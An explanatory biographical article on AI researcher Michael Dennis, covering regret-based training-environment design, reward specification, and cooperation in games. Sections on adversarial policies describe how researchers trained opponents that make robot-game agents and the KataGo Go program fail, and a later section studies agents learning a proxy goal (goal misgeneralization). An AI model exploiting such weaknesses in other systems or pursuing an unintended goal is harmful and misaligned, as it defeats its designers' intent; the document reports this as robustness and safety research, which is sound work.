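# Michael Dennis: from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to open-endedness research at Google DeepMind

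## Career, collaborators and first papers on AI

Michael Dennis is a computer scientist who works on how to specify tasks for AI agents and generate the environments they train in. He did his doctorate under Stuart Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and then joined the Open-Endedness team at Google DeepMind.

Most of his papers concern reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, an agent might have to find its way through mazes. The *reward function* defines the agent's task by scoring what it does, in this case with 100 points for reaching the goal, minus one point per step, and a limit of 100 steps. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, such as which way to turn at a junction given the walls it can see. A *level*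 is one setting of the environment's free parameters, here one layout of walls, start and goal.

*Regret* is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the policy's score there. If the shortest route takes 10 steps, the best possible score is 90. A policy that takes 30 steps scores 70, so its regret is 20. In a maze where walls seal off the goal, every policy scores −100, so regret is zero.

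A second, twistier maze has a shortest route of 20 steps. The wandering policy never finds the goal there, so its regret is 180. A slower policy takes 50 steps in the first maze and 70 in the second, for regrets of 40 and 50. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible, which here is the slower policy. Much of Dennis's later work relies on this criterion.

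### From geometry to CHAI

Dennis came to AI from theoretical computer science. In the acknowledgments of his doctoral thesis, *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, Dennis (2023) credits Ljubomir Perković with first bringing him into research. Perković has taught at DePaul University in Chicago since 2000, and the university's page *Ljubomir Perkovic* lists computational geometry first among his research interests.

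The two wrote a geometry paper together, *The Stretch Factor of Hexagon-Delaunay Triangulations* (Dennis, Perković and Türkoğlu, 2017), which settled one case of an old problem. A Delaunay triangulation connects points in the plane into triangles so that the circle through each triangle's corners has no other point inside it. Its stretch factor is the smallest number *t* such that the shortest path along the edges between any two points is at most *t* times the straight-line distance.

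After three decades of work, geometers knew only that the worst-case ratio of path length to straight-line distance in ordinary, circle-based triangulations lay between 1.5932 and 1.998. They had exact answers for two easier versions, which replace the circle with an equilateral triangle (2) or a square (about 2.61). Dennis and two colleagues showed that the answer for a regular hexagon is exactly 2. Bonichon had already constructed sets of points with ratios arbitrarily close to 2, so they had to prove that no set of points exceeds it. They did this by bounding the length of a path through the triangles crossed by the straight line between two points. The three considered their techniques at least as important as the result, because similar ones might someday give the exact answer for circles. The later papers on regret also look for worst-case bounds, but over training levels instead of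 sets of points.

CHAI's *Our People* lists Dennis as a doctoral student at Berkeley from 2016 to 2023, working on artificial intelligence and computational geometry. His work in geometry is probably why he also thanks Jonathan Shewchuk, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on triangular meshes, in the acknowledgments. Dennis thanks Shewchuk for support "even as my interests shifted", but mentions no joint paper.

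Dennis's interests shifted towards the work of Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig and founded CHAI in 2016 to study how to make AI systems reliably beneficial to people. Dennis says that Russell, as his adviser, put fundamental understanding ahead of publications and let him pursue questions that looked "excessively pedantic" by the field's usual standards. Russell chaired his thesis committee. The other members were Anca Dragan, who works on human-robot interaction, Sergey Levine, a specialist in RL and robotics, and Michael Littman, an RL researcher at Brown University. The thesis, on how designers write down the problems they want AI systems to solve, is dated Fall 2022, and the university published it in 2023.

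His stated aims changed less than his subject did. According to his CHAI profile, he was trying to close the gap between game theory and how engineers train interacting agents, to get better assurances about performance and stability. In January 2021 the reinforcement learning (RL) podcast TalkRL released a long interview with him, and CHAI posted a short notice about it, *Michael Dennis on TalkRL Podcast*. In the show notes, *Michael Dennis on Human-Compatible AI, Game Theory, PAIRED, ARCTIC, EPIC*, he said he was interested in "robustness in RL and multi-agent RL" as a way to make the interaction between AI systems and society more beneficial.

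### Attacking agents that had learned to win

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) is the earliest AI paper on Dennis's ML Anthology page. It studied robustness by making systems fail. Adam Gleave, a fellow doctoral student at CHAI, led the work, with Dennis, the research engineer Cody Wild, Neel Kant, Levine and Russell as co-authors. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020.

Researchers already knew that they could fool a neural network by altering its input slightly, for example by changing a few pixels of an image. To use this attack on an RL agent, someone must be able to edit what the agent perceives. Gleave, Dennis and their co-authors asked whether a weaker and more realistic attacker could make a competent opponent fail just by the way it moved its own body in a shared environment.

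They tested this in two-player simulated robot games that other researchers had built for earlier work on competition. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shoot-out. In *Sumo*, which has a humanoid version and a four-legged "ant" version, each player tries to knock the other over or out of a ring. Each player receives numbers, not images, that describe its own body and the position of its opponent's. The victims were policies that the games' creators had already trained by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself.

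The attack holds the victim's policy fixed, which makes the victim part of the attacker's environment and turns a two-player game into an ordinary single-agent RL problem. A standard RL algorithm can then train the attacker with a simple reward, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. The attacker observes the victim's movements but not its internal workings. Training the attacker took 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the number used to train the victims.

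In *You Shall Not Pass*, the resulting blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normally trained one. It never stood up. Instead, it fell to the ground and waved its limbs, and the runner, which had learned to get past strong opponents, toppled over with hardly any contact. The attackers in *Kick and Defend* and humanoid *Sumo* behaved just as oddly. The method gained little with ant bodies, which the authors attribute to an ant's position taking fewer numbers to describe, leaving an attacker less to manipulate.

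To test whether the attacker was winning through some physical trick, the researchers blinded the victim by replacing the numbers for the opponent's position with fixed, ordinary values. A blinded runner does worse than one that can see against a normal blocker, as expected, but far better against the adversarial blocker. The harm therefore comes through what the victim observes. The attacker arranges its limbs into positions that the victim never met in self-play, and these disrupt the victim's control of its own body. The activations in the victim's network also differed substantially between adversarial and normal opponents, which fits this account.

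In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, ideal self-play would end at an equilibrium, where no opponent can push a player below a guaranteed score. An opponent that wins 86 percent of the time after a brief training run shows that these victims were far from equilibrium, however good they looked against each other. One could object that the victims were fairly crude agents in a handful of games, and that a defender could keep training. When a victim was retrained against its adversary, it learned to beat that adversary, but a fresh run of the same attack found another one, which worked by tripping the victim up.

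### The same attack on a superhuman Go program

The objection that the victims were crude did not apply to a second paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go well beyond the level of the best humans. In 2022 and 2023 a larger group led by Tony Wang and Gleave, again including Dennis, Levine and Russell, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. FAR.AI, the safety research organisation that Gleave founded, lists Dennis on the paper as *Michael D. Dennis*. It reports that the adversaries trick KataGo into serious blunders rather than learning to play Go better than it does.

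The first version of the attack got KataGo to end the game early, in positions that a human referee would have given to KataGo but that the formal computer rules scored for the adversary. Many Go players considered this a technicality. The researchers then found an attack that avoided this objection. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat until it can no longer save the stones, and it loses a large part of the board. This adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Strong human players learned the attack and used it without computer help, and it also worked against other Go programs that the adversary had never played.

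KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues, a partly overlapping team without Dennis, examined that defence and others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They tried training against hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Several of these defences stopped the known attack, but none held up against a new adversary trained against the defended program. The wrestling robots had shown the same pattern on a small scale. The result is discouraging for a board game with perfect information and exact rules, and it is better evidence than the original experiments that a program with high average skill can still perform very badly in the worst case.

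### How much to risk on cooperation

Dennis worked on two papers with Andrew Critch, a research scientist at CHAI whose interests include game theory and the dynamics of AI races. The first, written with Levine and others in 2020, introduced PAIRED, an algorithm that generates training levels. He wrote the second, *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (ARCTIC, 2021), with Critch, Charlotte Roman and Russell. Dennis names Roman, its first author, among the people he advised as a student.

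Methods that teach agents to cooperate tend to leave them open to exploitation. In the paper, Roman and her co-authors prove that some of this risk is unavoidable, because an agent that will never risk a loss can never make the first cooperative move. They also show that the necessary risk can be tiny, since the returns to cooperation can grow exponentially from a small stake.

A worked example, with payoffs chosen for convenience, makes the growth visible. Two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each 1 point and mutual defection 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each player starts with a "risk capital" of 0.01 points and cooperates with a probability *p* equal to its capital, so that its expected loss in a round can never exceed what it has set aside. If both follow the rule, the expected gain per round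 is

p² · 1 + p(1 − p) · (−1) + (1 − p)p · 2 = p.

The capital doubles every round on average, from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.04, and passes 1 after seven rounds. Both players can then cooperate all the time. Against a partner who always defects, the same player loses 0.01 points in expectation and then stops.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm had used similar bookkeeping in 2015 for zero-sum games, letting a player risk only what it had already gained from an opponent's mistakes. TalkRL lists their paper among the references for Dennis's interview. ARCTIC also lets players risk a small amount at the start, because otherwise two cautious players would wait for each other forever. The ARCTIC paper turns the idea into a training method and tests it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation pays off only if both sides commit to it. These are very small games,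 and the bookkeeping depends on knowing how much a player could lose with each choice, which is rarely possible in real negotiations.

A third kind of problem arises when two agents want the same thing but have trained separately. In one example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Players who have never met should choose the 0.9 lever, since nothing distinguishes the other nine. An existing method called other-play formalises that reasoning. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Johannes Treutlein, Dennis, Caspar Oesterheld and Jakob Foerster showed that other-play can still leave several equally good but incompatible solutions, and so does not solve the problem as its proponents had described it. They supplied a tie-breaking rule that does,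 but argued that needing such an arbitrary rule counts against the problem statement, because the field had set out to avoid arbitrary conventions. Treutlein was another of the researchers Dennis advised.

### London, Oxford and Google DeepMind

Gleave remained a close collaborator. He and Dennis wrote a paper with Russell and two DeepMind researchers, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, on EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. But from 2021 Dennis published mainly with a group in London and Oxford. Of the seven papers that ML Anthology lists for him from 2020 to 2023, four are on automatic environment design with this group: Minqi Jiang, Jack Parker-Holder, Tim Rocktäschel and, on all but the last of the four, Edward Grefenstette and Foerster.

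Nearly all of them had two affiliations at the time, and several later moved to the same employer. Dennis was a student at Berkeley throughout most of this period. Jiang was a doctoral student at University College London (UCL) who also worked at FAIR, the AI research laboratory of Facebook, now Meta. Rocktäschel held a post at UCL and managed researchers at FAIR. Grefenstette led RL research at FAIR before he left for the company Cohere. Foerster moved from FAIR to a faculty post at Oxford in 2021. Parker-Holder was a doctoral student at Oxford, and according to TWIML's *Jack Parker-Holder*, he interned at FAIR's London office with Rocktäschel and Grefenstette.

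Part of this circle met in DARK (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge), a UCL laboratory headed by Rocktäschel. DARK is separate from Meta and Google DeepMind, though the overlap in people is large. In September 2025, Rocktäschel described himself as both leader of DeepMind's Open-Endedness team and principal investigator of DARK. Grefenstette became a director of research at DeepMind. Parker-Holder also went there, and SXSW London's *Jack Parker-Holder* lists him as head of its World Models team. Roberta Raileanu, whom Air Street Press profiled in 2026 as a leader of work on the Open-Endedness team, also advises doctoral students connected to DARK.

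Dennis followed the same route to DeepMind. According to CHAI's alumni list, his doctorate ended in 2023 and he went on to be a researcher at DeepMind, but neither CHAI nor his later profiles give a joining date. The most recent dated description of his post, MATS's *Michael Dennis* (December 2025), lists him as a research scientist on the Open-Endedness team. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, credits him with a part in Genie 1 and Genie 2, DeepMind's systems for generating playable worlds. It says he now aims to use decision theory, game theory and the study of problem specifications to develop safe and controllable open-ended systems that remain compatible with the ones now driving AI discovery.

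## Automatic design of training environments

An engineer who trains a robot in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin has to decide how the objects will lie. The engineer can easily specify that each object's position varies, but will struggle to list every awkward pile the robot will meet. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed having an algorithm come up with these cases. The problem, which they called *unsupervised environment design* (UED), is to generate levels that suit an agent's further training, given its current policy and an environment with free parameters. Dennis shared first authorship with Natasha Jaques of Google.

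Two earlier methods fit this description, and both do badly in a simple maze task. *Domain randomisation* generates levels at random, but randomly scattered blocks hardly ever form corridors, so the agent learns little about mazes. *Minimax training* uses an adversary, a second network that builds levels and earns reward when the agent scores badly. The adversary can earn reward most reliably by walling off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from an impossible maze.

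Dennis and his co-authors wanted levels that were hard but solvable, so they trained the adversary to maximise regret instead. A walled-off maze has zero regret because no agent can solve it, so it gives the adversary no reward. If the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, the agent's policy is a minimax regret policy.

All three approaches match rules that decision theorists had proposed for making choices when probabilities are unknown. Random levels correspond to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, minimax training to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and regret to Leonard Savage's 1951 rule. The 2020 paper makes a more practical argument than Dennis's later thesis, which defends worst-case objectives on philosophical grounds.

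Suppose one policy scores 75 in each of five levels. Five other policies each score 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different level. Training on random levels favours one of the policies that fail, because they average 80. But their worst regret is 100, while the first policy's is 25, so minimax regret selects the policy that never fails. This is an example of a general theorem, which has two conditions. The gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread of scores within either group, and some policy must succeed wherever success is possible. Every minimax regret policy then also succeeds wherever success is possible. The maze scoring in the previous section just meets the first condition, because successes score between 0 and 99 and failures score −100, giving a gap of 100 and a spread of 99.

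### PAIRED

Nobody knows the best possible score in a newly generated level, so an algorithm has to estimate it. The 2020 paper does this with a second agent. Its method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three networks together: the *protagonist*, which is the agent the designer wants; an *antagonist* that plays the same levels; and the adversary. Each round has four steps.

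1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze task it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. An RL update adjusts all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

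With a return of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, three levels show what the adversary learns to build.

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Instructive | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The adversary is rewarded only for the instructive level. The agents' actual reward is also higher for faster solutions. An agent that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T receives 1 − 0.9·M/T. With T at 250, the adversary receives 0.93 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 20 steps and the protagonist fails, and 0.64 if the antagonist takes 100 steps. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to find a harder one, which creates a curriculum.

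Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist's policy in PAIRED is minimax regret under two conditions. The three networks must be at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the antagonist and adversary must also be unable to do better against the protagonist by changing their strategies together. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as a single player, which leaves a two-player zero-sum game. The second condition matters because the adversary gains nothing by building a level that the antagonist cannot solve, and the antagonist gains nothing by mastering a level that never appears. Without it, the paper's guarantee is only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak. Neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues note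 that multi-agent learning may not.

In the maze experiments, Dennis and his colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation (training on random levels), minimax training, and a version of minimax training with populations of agents and adversaries. Only PAIRED kept producing longer solvable mazes as training went on. They then tested the agents on unseen layouts, with five training runs (seeds) per method and ten trials per run. All methods did well on the easiest layouts. On a hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 percent of trials, minimax agents in 10 percent and domain randomisation agents in none. On a second hard maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent and the other two groups in none. Each rate is based on only 50 trials, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates. They had also tuned the methods on validation levels that included a different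 maze and a different labyrinth.

A second experiment used a simulated one-legged hopper. The adversary applied extra forces to the joints, and its maximum strength rose over 300 training iterations from 10% to 100% of the agent's own. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the agent's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary left the task feasible, and the hopper trained with it performed better under altered physics at test time.

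### Dropping the learned adversary

PAIRED's weak point is its adversary, which has to place dozens of blocks before it gets any feedback on the maze and adapts slowly as the agents change. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), a simpler method, generates levels at random instead of training an adversary. It scores each level by how much the agent might still learn from it and replays those with high scores. PLR worked well in practice, but nobody had a theory to explain why.

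In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) derived a theoretical guarantee for PLR by treating it as a game with two teachers, one that generates levels at random and one that selects high-regret levels for replay. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible scores, where p is the share of training on replayed levels. This bound is uninformative at p = 0.5, since regret can never exceed the range of scores, and it guarantees the minimum only when p = 1. Robust PLR therefore trains on less data, updating the agent's policy only on replayed levels and using new random levels only to estimate their regret.

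Over ten runs in mazes, Robust PLR beat both ordinary PLR and training on random levels, and after 250 million steps it did much better than PAIRED did after 3 billion. Jiang and colleagues also tested agents in a car-racing game, on 20 copies of Formula One tracks. Robust PLR again beat PLR, with half as many policy updates. PAIRED did worse than training on random tracks, because its adversary found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist's driving deteriorated. The researchers still had no proof that training converges, and they warned that random search might find few useful levels in larger design spaces.

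ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), addresses that second problem. It uses the same replay scheme but also makes small random changes to levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding or removing a few blocks, and keeps the edited levels that have high estimated regret. Mazes that start as empty rooms soon become intricate. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so levels close to a high-regret one are worth searching.

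ACCEL agents solved 53 percent of randomly generated 51-by-51 mazes, which were far larger than any they had trained on. PLR agents solved 25 percent, and the other methods failed. Without being taught to, the successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping to one wall until they reached the goal. On rough terrain, a two-legged walker trained with ACCEL reached about 75 percent of optimal performance, almost three times PLR's result, but it succeeded only 12 percent of the time on the hardest class of terrain.

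### When high-regret levels mislead

A curriculum changes how often the agent meets each situation, which can teach it the wrong probabilities. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car that cannot see in advance which roads are icy. To use invented payoffs, driving fast might earn 10 on a dry road and −100 on ice, while driving slowly earns 4 on either. If 2 percent of roads are icy, driving fast earns 7.8 on average and is the better choice. If a curriculum makes half the roads icy because the car still has most to learn there, that average falls to −45, and the car learns to drive slowly even on dry roads.

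If the car could see the ice, the extra practice would do no harm, because it could drive differently on ice. Drawing the hidden conditions at their true frequency removes the bias, but then the car hardly ever practises on ice. A method called SAMPLR lets the curriculum choose the levels and corrects what the agent learns from each step. Given what the agent has observed so far, SAMPLR draws a possible state of the world according to the true odds, simulates the agent's action from that state, and trains the agent on the simulated outcome. A policy that is optimal on these corrected outcomes is provably also optimal under the true odds, for every situation that comes up in training. In two test domains, SAMPLR succeeded where Robust PLR failed. It requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. It also requires the true frequencies, which an engineer may know for ice but probably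 not for rarer hazards.

Hidden information causes a different problem when it makes some regret unavoidable. In a T-shaped corridor with a reward of 1 at the end of one arm and −1 at the end of the other, and nothing to indicate which is which, an agent can only guess, for an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1. Suppose the training environments also include ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 each, where regret can never exceed 0.9. A regret-maximising adversary will keep choosing the corridors forever, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. The agent may never learn to solve the mazes, yet its policy still counts as minimax regret.

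Beukman, Coward and colleagues, including Dennis, named this problem *regret stagnation* in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Their remedy, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, works in rounds. The first round finds an ordinary minimax regret policy. Each later round freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary has already used, then minimises the worst regret over the remaining levels, until every level is covered. They prove that the policy remains minimax regret throughout and that no round raises the worst regret on the levels still to come. However, frozen behaviour can still hold the agent back in a later level that looks the same as an earlier one. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, clearly beat standard regret-based training in tasks with a lot of unavoidable regret, but they present it as a proof of concept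 because running rounds until every level is covered is infeasible in practice.

### Whether the algorithms measure regret

Robust PLR and ACCEL estimate regret from the agent's value network, which predicts the score the agent will get. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which outcomes beat the predictions. *Maximum Monte Carlo* subtracts the prediction from the best score the agent has ever achieved in the level. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the agent's success rate, though a measure of regret should fall. Positive value loss was so noisy that it was often high for levels the agent had already mastered. The likely cause is that the agent sees little of its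 surroundings and so predicts its score badly.

They proposed scoring levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores 0. They sampled a large number of random levels and trained on the most learnable ones. This beat random levels and PLR in all four of their test settings, and ACCEL in the settings where they ran it. The advantage was clearest on the levels where each agent did worst. In the standard maze domain, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, the usual test in the earlier papers.

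This is a serious criticism of the algorithms, but not of minimax regret as an objective. When Rutherford and colleagues gave the training method near-exact regret on solvable levels, it matched learnability. Learnability also gives a score of 0 to a solvable level that the agent has never solved, even though regret on that level is as high as it can be. A worst-case guarantee is mainly about such levels.

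Some later work favours learnability, while other work tries to improve regret estimates. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that regret is often impractical as a score even in principle, because high-regret levels may not help the agent learn. They point out that the learnability score, p(1 − p), is the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of the 2024 findings. *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keep regret as the target and try to estimate it better. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises learnability for its blind spot, and PAIRED because the antagonist can end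 up with no learning signal, which makes the regret estimate bad. Its own method trains a classifier to judge which levels are feasible. None of these papers has settled how to recognise a solvable level before any agent has solved it.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The papers so far concern whether an agent can cope with new levels. An agent may remain capable in a new level but use its skill for something the designer did not intend, a failure known as *goal misgeneralization*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), with Dennis as last author, examines whether regret-based training helps to prevent it.

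Their main example is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all training levels, the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" require the same behaviour. A mouse that has learned the second goal does well in these levels but still goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal (the corner) can fall short on the true goal (the cheese) by more than some amount C. Such levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

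Let V be a policy's expected return on the true goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be a small allowance for imperfect training. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

V(π, training) ≥ best possible V(training) − ε

V(π, deployment) < best possible V(deployment) − βC.

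For example, if 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, a mouse that ignores the cheese in all of them loses at most 0.01 in average return. If every deployment level is distinguishing and C is 0.9, it loses more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy can appear well trained, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

The second theorem concerns policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. Every such policy satisfies

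V(π, deployment) ≥ best possible V(deployment) − ε

for any mix of levels in deployment. If the mouse ignored the cheese, an adversary could move it away from the corner and produce high regret, so a policy with low worst-case regret cannot have learned the wrong goal in this sense. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, and the bound weakens if it cannot. The two theorems also use ε differently. Coming within 0.01 of the best average is much easier than coming within 0.01 of the best worst case, so the second theorem leaves open whether real training can get there.

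The tests used three grid worlds. *Cheese in the Corner* is the example above. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The rare levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs.

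Domain randomisation produced the wrong goal in *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests* until about 10 percent of training levels were distinguishing. In *Cheese on a Dish*, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. Robust PLR and ACCEL mostly avoided the wrong goal even when distinguishing levels were much rarer, because they picked out those levels and replayed them. In *Cheese in the Corner*, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1 percent. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the true best score for each level. It then avoided the wrong goal in all three worlds at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

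That last result depends on information that real training lacks. With a practical estimate of regret, calculated as the best score seen so far in the level minus the current average, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in *Keys and Chests*. A mouse seldom gets a high score in a level with only three chests, so the best score seen and the estimated regret both stay low, and the method passes over the levels that would have corrected the mouse. Rutherford and colleagues had identified this problem, but here it also affects which goal the agent learns. Learnability might not fix it, since a mouse that never fetches cheese from outside the corner has a success rate of 0 there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested learnability against goal misgeneralization.

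A regret-based method also has to be able to reach the rare levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the edits could do this, ACCEL sometimes learned the right goal even though none of the original training levels were distinguishing. World generators such as DeepMind's Genie might add more levels.

More levels will not help if the reward is wrong in them. The mouse learns to leave the corner only because the reward function rewards reaching the cheese wherever it lies. A designer who had never imagined cheese elsewhere might have rewarded reaching the corner instead, and the adversary would then find no regret when the mouse goes there. The paper assumes a reliable reward signal in the rare levels, acknowledges that reward functions are liable to be wrong there, and leaves the problem to future work.

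## Stating, comparing and learning objectives

In an interview with TalkRL, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah said that designers often write the wrong reward function because they have not thought through every situation that could arise. In reinforcement learning, the function is taken to define the best behaviour in all of them. Dennis has worked on a theory of how to write reward functions, a way to compare two of them, and, with Shah, agents that keep learning what people want while they act.

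### What to leave out of a specification

A *problem specification* is the explicit formal statement of a task that a designer gives to an AI system, including any reward function, simulator or data. In the thesis, Dennis argues that computers now solve stated problems so well that stating them is often the harder part. Dennis treats a specification as a compressed message from the designer to the computer, like a JPEG image. A JPEG encoder discards fine detail that the eye hardly notices, and the decoder fills the gaps with something that looks much the same. A good specification also omits most of the real task and still produces good behaviour.

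Suppose a car's brakes fail on a hill that ends in a cliff, and the driver can steer into a wall after 200 metres or another after 800. The driver should clearly hit the first wall, because the car is only getting faster. The description omits the speed, slope and likely injuries, but they would change only how bad the crash is, not which wall to choose.

*Specification error* is the performance a designer loses by specifying the wrong problem. Dennis splits it in two by imagining a corrected specification that covers the same features as the original but describes them truthfully. Say the best possible policy scores 100, the policy from the corrected specification 85, and the policy from the original 60. The 15 points between the first two are *underspecification error*, which comes from leaving things out, and the 25 points between the last two are *misspecification error*, which comes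 from false statements. Misspecification error can be negative if a false statement makes up for an omission.

The value of stating a fact depends on what else the designer has stated. For example, a test might have two true-or-false questions and award 10 points only if both answers are right. An agent that guesses on both questions scores 2.5 points on average. Telling it one answer raises the average to 5, and telling it the other raises it to 10, so the second answer is worth twice as much as the first. If the test instead awarded 10 points for getting at least one question right, the second answer would be worth nothing. Dennis avoids the usual Bayesian measure of the value of information because it requires a prior, which the designer would also have to specify.

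More information can also do harm. Dennis shows this with a game called "pay to guess the bit", in which the agent can guess a hidden bit or take a safe payment.

| Action | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | C | 0 |
| Guess 1 | 0 | C |
| Take the safe payment | I | I |

Suppose C is 10 and I is 9, so guessing is better than taking I only if the agent is more than 90 percent sure. If the bit is a fair coin and the designer doesn't state the odds, the agent assumes they are even and takes the 9. Stating the odds correctly would not change this, but if the designer mistakenly gives a 95 percent chance of 0, the agent guesses and its average falls to 5. In a second game, I is only 2 and the bit is 0 in 95 percent of cases. An agent that isn't told the odds again assumes they are even, so it guesses blindly and averages 5, while one that knows the odds averages 9.5. A mistake in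 stating the odds lowers that average only if it puts the probability of a 0 below one half.

Dennis analyses a designer who faces many such games and states each probability with some random error. The designer does best to state the probabilities for games like the second one first. Once only games like the first remain, each new statement adds more misspecification error than it removes in underspecification error. Total error therefore falls and then rises, much as a statistical model's error does when it gains too many parameters. The result depends on the agent filling gaps with sensible defaults and on the designer knowing the true odds when choosing which to state. A real designer knows neither the odds nor the size of their own mistakes, so the result is more useful as a warning against stating too much than as a rule for when to stop.

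### Telling an agent about its own limits

Some facts about a task are easy to state only by referring to the agent. For example, "You are unlikely to make money on the stock market" is short and, for most people, true. An explanation of why each of a person's investment schemes would fail could be endless, and the simple explanation, that nobody can beat the market, is false. Dennis uses the term *self-referential claims* for statements about how an agent's own policy will perform. A standard Bayesian agent can work out such a belief from its model of the world, but a designer cannot give it that belief directly.

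The thesis gives the example of an agent whose car has broken down. A working engine is worth 25 and a mechanic costs 5, so calling the mechanic guarantees 20. The agent has time to try one repair itself, which is worth doing only if the chance of success is at least 80 percent. It is 90 percent sure that there is water in the fuel, but the real fault is the ignition timing. If a friend rules out water, the agent becomes 90 percent sure that the air intake is blocked. The friend has to rule out four faults before the agent is unsure enough to call the mechanic. If the friend instead tells the agent that it has at most an even chance of fixing the engine, it calls the mechanic at once, provided it applies this to every repair it considers. If it applies the claim only to its original plan, it rules out water and goes on to the air intake.

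Worst-case objectives can be understood in the same way. Maximising worst-case utility amounts to believing that "the world is one of the worst for your policy", and Dennis interprets minimax regret, the criterion behind PAIRED, similarly. This leads him to claim in his thesis that a Bayesian designer may do best to build an agent that is not Bayesian.

Dennis argues for this informally with the example of chess. A Bayesian specification needs a belief about the opponent, but any simple opponent model that a designer could write down will play imperfect chess, so an agent trained to beat it may not play well. A policy that is optimal against the worst-case opponent will do well against anyone, and a designer can specify this objective in a single line.

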